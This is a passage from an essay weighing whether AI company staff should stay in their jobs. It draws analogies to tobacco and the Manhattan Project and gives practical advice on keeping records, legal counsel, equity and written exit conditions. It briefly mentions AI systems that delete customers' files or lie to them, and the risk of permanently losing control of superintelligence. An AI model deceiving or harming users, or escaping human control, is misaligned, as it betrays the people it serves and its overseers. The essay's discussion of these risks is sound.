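| Certainty of harm | Staff who stay once the evidence is in know they are doing harm | The greatest harm is a forecast, and informed people disagree about it | No |
| Size of benefit | The benefits are too small to excuse the harm, as with cigarettes | AI might prevent most deaths from disease | No |
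| Openness about the danger | Insiders help most by revealing that the product is dangerous | Leaders already say so, but keep many details secret | In part |
| Power of scarce staff | Objectors rarely change what a company makes | Staff forced concessions in 2018 and 2023 by acting together | In part |
| Replaceability | "Someone else would do it" is a poor excuse for people who are hard to replace | Companies pay millions of dollars for such people | Yes |
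| Legal protection | The law protects people who report crimes better than people who report legal dangers | California protects some safety staff, and a broader federal bill was still pending in August 2026 | Yes |
| Making the product safe from inside | Companies support safety work until it threatens sales | Customers want reliable AI, but the worst dangers may require costly delays | In part |

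AI's harms are less certain than those of cigarettes, and in this respect AI is closer to the atomic bomb. Many Manhattan Project scientists also joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had given up. An AI employee who says "better us than them" should likewise keep checking how close competitors are to building the same technology.

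AI companies are unusually open about the general danger of their product. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better ways of aligning it, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A Philip Morris director probably wouldn't have written anything similar about cigarettes in 1960. So an insider who reveals only that AI companies fear their own product now adds very little to what the public knows. Outsiders need more specific information, such as what a test found or whether managers overruled the people who ran it.

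Talking openly about a danger doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk from an aeroplane or a drug. But a danger that colleagues discuss every day can become routine, as reports of burning cars did for Dennis Gioia at Ford.

AI employees who are hard to replace have more power than most earlier objectors did, but mainly when they act together. They may soon lose that power because AI could take over their research, a risk tobacco chemists never faced from their own product. An employee who plans to object only when things get really bad may no longer have much influence by then.

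*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says the federal bill would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to substantial dangers. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that it could leave out contractors who test frontier models and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. It is also unclear whether a company that took back an employee's shares would be breaking the law. Gitau and colleagues think a court might treat shares in a private company as too speculative to count, and say that adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

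Hoping to make AI safe by working inside an AI company is like hoping to develop a safer cigarette inside a tobacco company. The safer cigarette failed partly because its success would have made other brands look dangerous. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* raises the concern that safety research also helps companies sell models. It adds that managers can order staff to do research they never signed up for and fire those who refuse.

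Unlike smokers, who couldn't tell for themselves whether one cigarette was less toxic than another, businesses notice when an AI system deletes their files or lies to them, and they have good reason to pay more for one that doesn't. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to fix these faults. They have much less reason to fix a danger that would first appear in a later, more capable model, especially if doing so means falling behind a rival. Safety staff should expect more support for fixing faults that customers notice, but that support doesn't prove they would get any for work on future dangers.

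### Practices for employees

Keeping records of concerns is the lesson with the best evidence. Documents support much of what Victor DeNoble told Congress about Philip Morris, and Dan Applegate's memo showed what Convair had known about the DC-10's cargo door. Reports by Purdue's sales staff helped Massachusetts work out when the company had learned about particular doctors.

But these records were useful mostly after people had died. We also know only about the ones that survived, and nobody can count the memos that companies destroyed. An employee has a better chance of preventing harm if they ask for a written answer by a certain date and decide beforehand whom to approach next if none comes. A dated note of what the employee said, to whom, and the reply is usually enough of a record. Taking confidential documents home is much riskier, as Merrell Williams found. Even for the notes, a lawyer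 should advise on where to keep them.

There is also strong evidence that people sign away too much. DeNoble's confidentiality agreement had no expiry date, Jeffrey Wigand's was for life, and OpenAI's exit agreements kept former staff quiet until 2024. Nobody has tested whether seeing a lawyer before signing leads to better outcomes, but it's hard to see how someone could judge such a contract without legal advice.

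Employees should consult a lawyer the company doesn't pay, and it is best to do so before accepting the job, when they have the most bargaining power. They can ask whether the contract forbids criticism, whether the company can take back shares they have already earned, and which authorities they may still contact. Some clauses restrict employees less than they appear to. For example, American securities rules forbid companies to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the regulator.

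Only indirect evidence supports building up savings that don't depend on unsold shares. Employees exposed a larger share of frauds in healthcare, where the law often rewards them, than in other industries, so money seems to affect who speaks up. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement shows how much of a person's wealth a company can threaten. But no study has compared AI staff who have savings with those who don't.

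Shares also affect judgement while someone is still in the job. A person with $20 million in unsold shares would lose $2 million if their warning lowered the share price by 10 percent. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he planned his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see its shares lose value, but he admitted that the shares might still distort his incentives. One reader asked why he took equity at all, when his job might require him to decide that further training was unsafe. That is a good question for anyone with the power to delay a model. Most people will probably take the shares anyway, but they could reduce the problem by selling them as early as the rules allow and not investing the money in other AI companies.

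Asking outsiders to review one's reasons is sensible, though there is little evidence that it helps. An employee who talks only to colleagues may gradually come to share their ease with the work, as Hugh Gusterson did among the weapons designers. The reviewer should be neither a shareholder in the company nor a professional critic of it. One useful exercise is to replace the company's name with a rival's in the argument for staying, then ask the reviewer whether it is still convincing. The employee can do this without disclosing anything confidential, which matters because OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for sharing sensitive information.

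Writing down conditions for leaving in advance is the least tested of these practices. Experiments by the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and others suggest that people are more likely to do something if they decide beforehand when and how they will do it. But these experiments mostly involved things like exercise and studying, which are much easier than resigning from a very well-paid job. James Franck took a similar precaution by securing the promise of a hearing when he joined the Manhattan Project, but it didn't change the decision to use the bomb.

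A condition for leaving should be specific enough for someone else to tell whether it has been met. People can argue over whether "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless" has been met, because they disagree about what counts as reckless. Better conditions would be "I'll leave if we release a model that has failed one of our own published safety tests" or "I'll leave if we still have no plan for controlling superintelligence by the end of 2027". A friend outside the company can keep a copy. The employee should be able to change a condition that turns out to be badly chosen, but should explain the change to that friend before the deadline.
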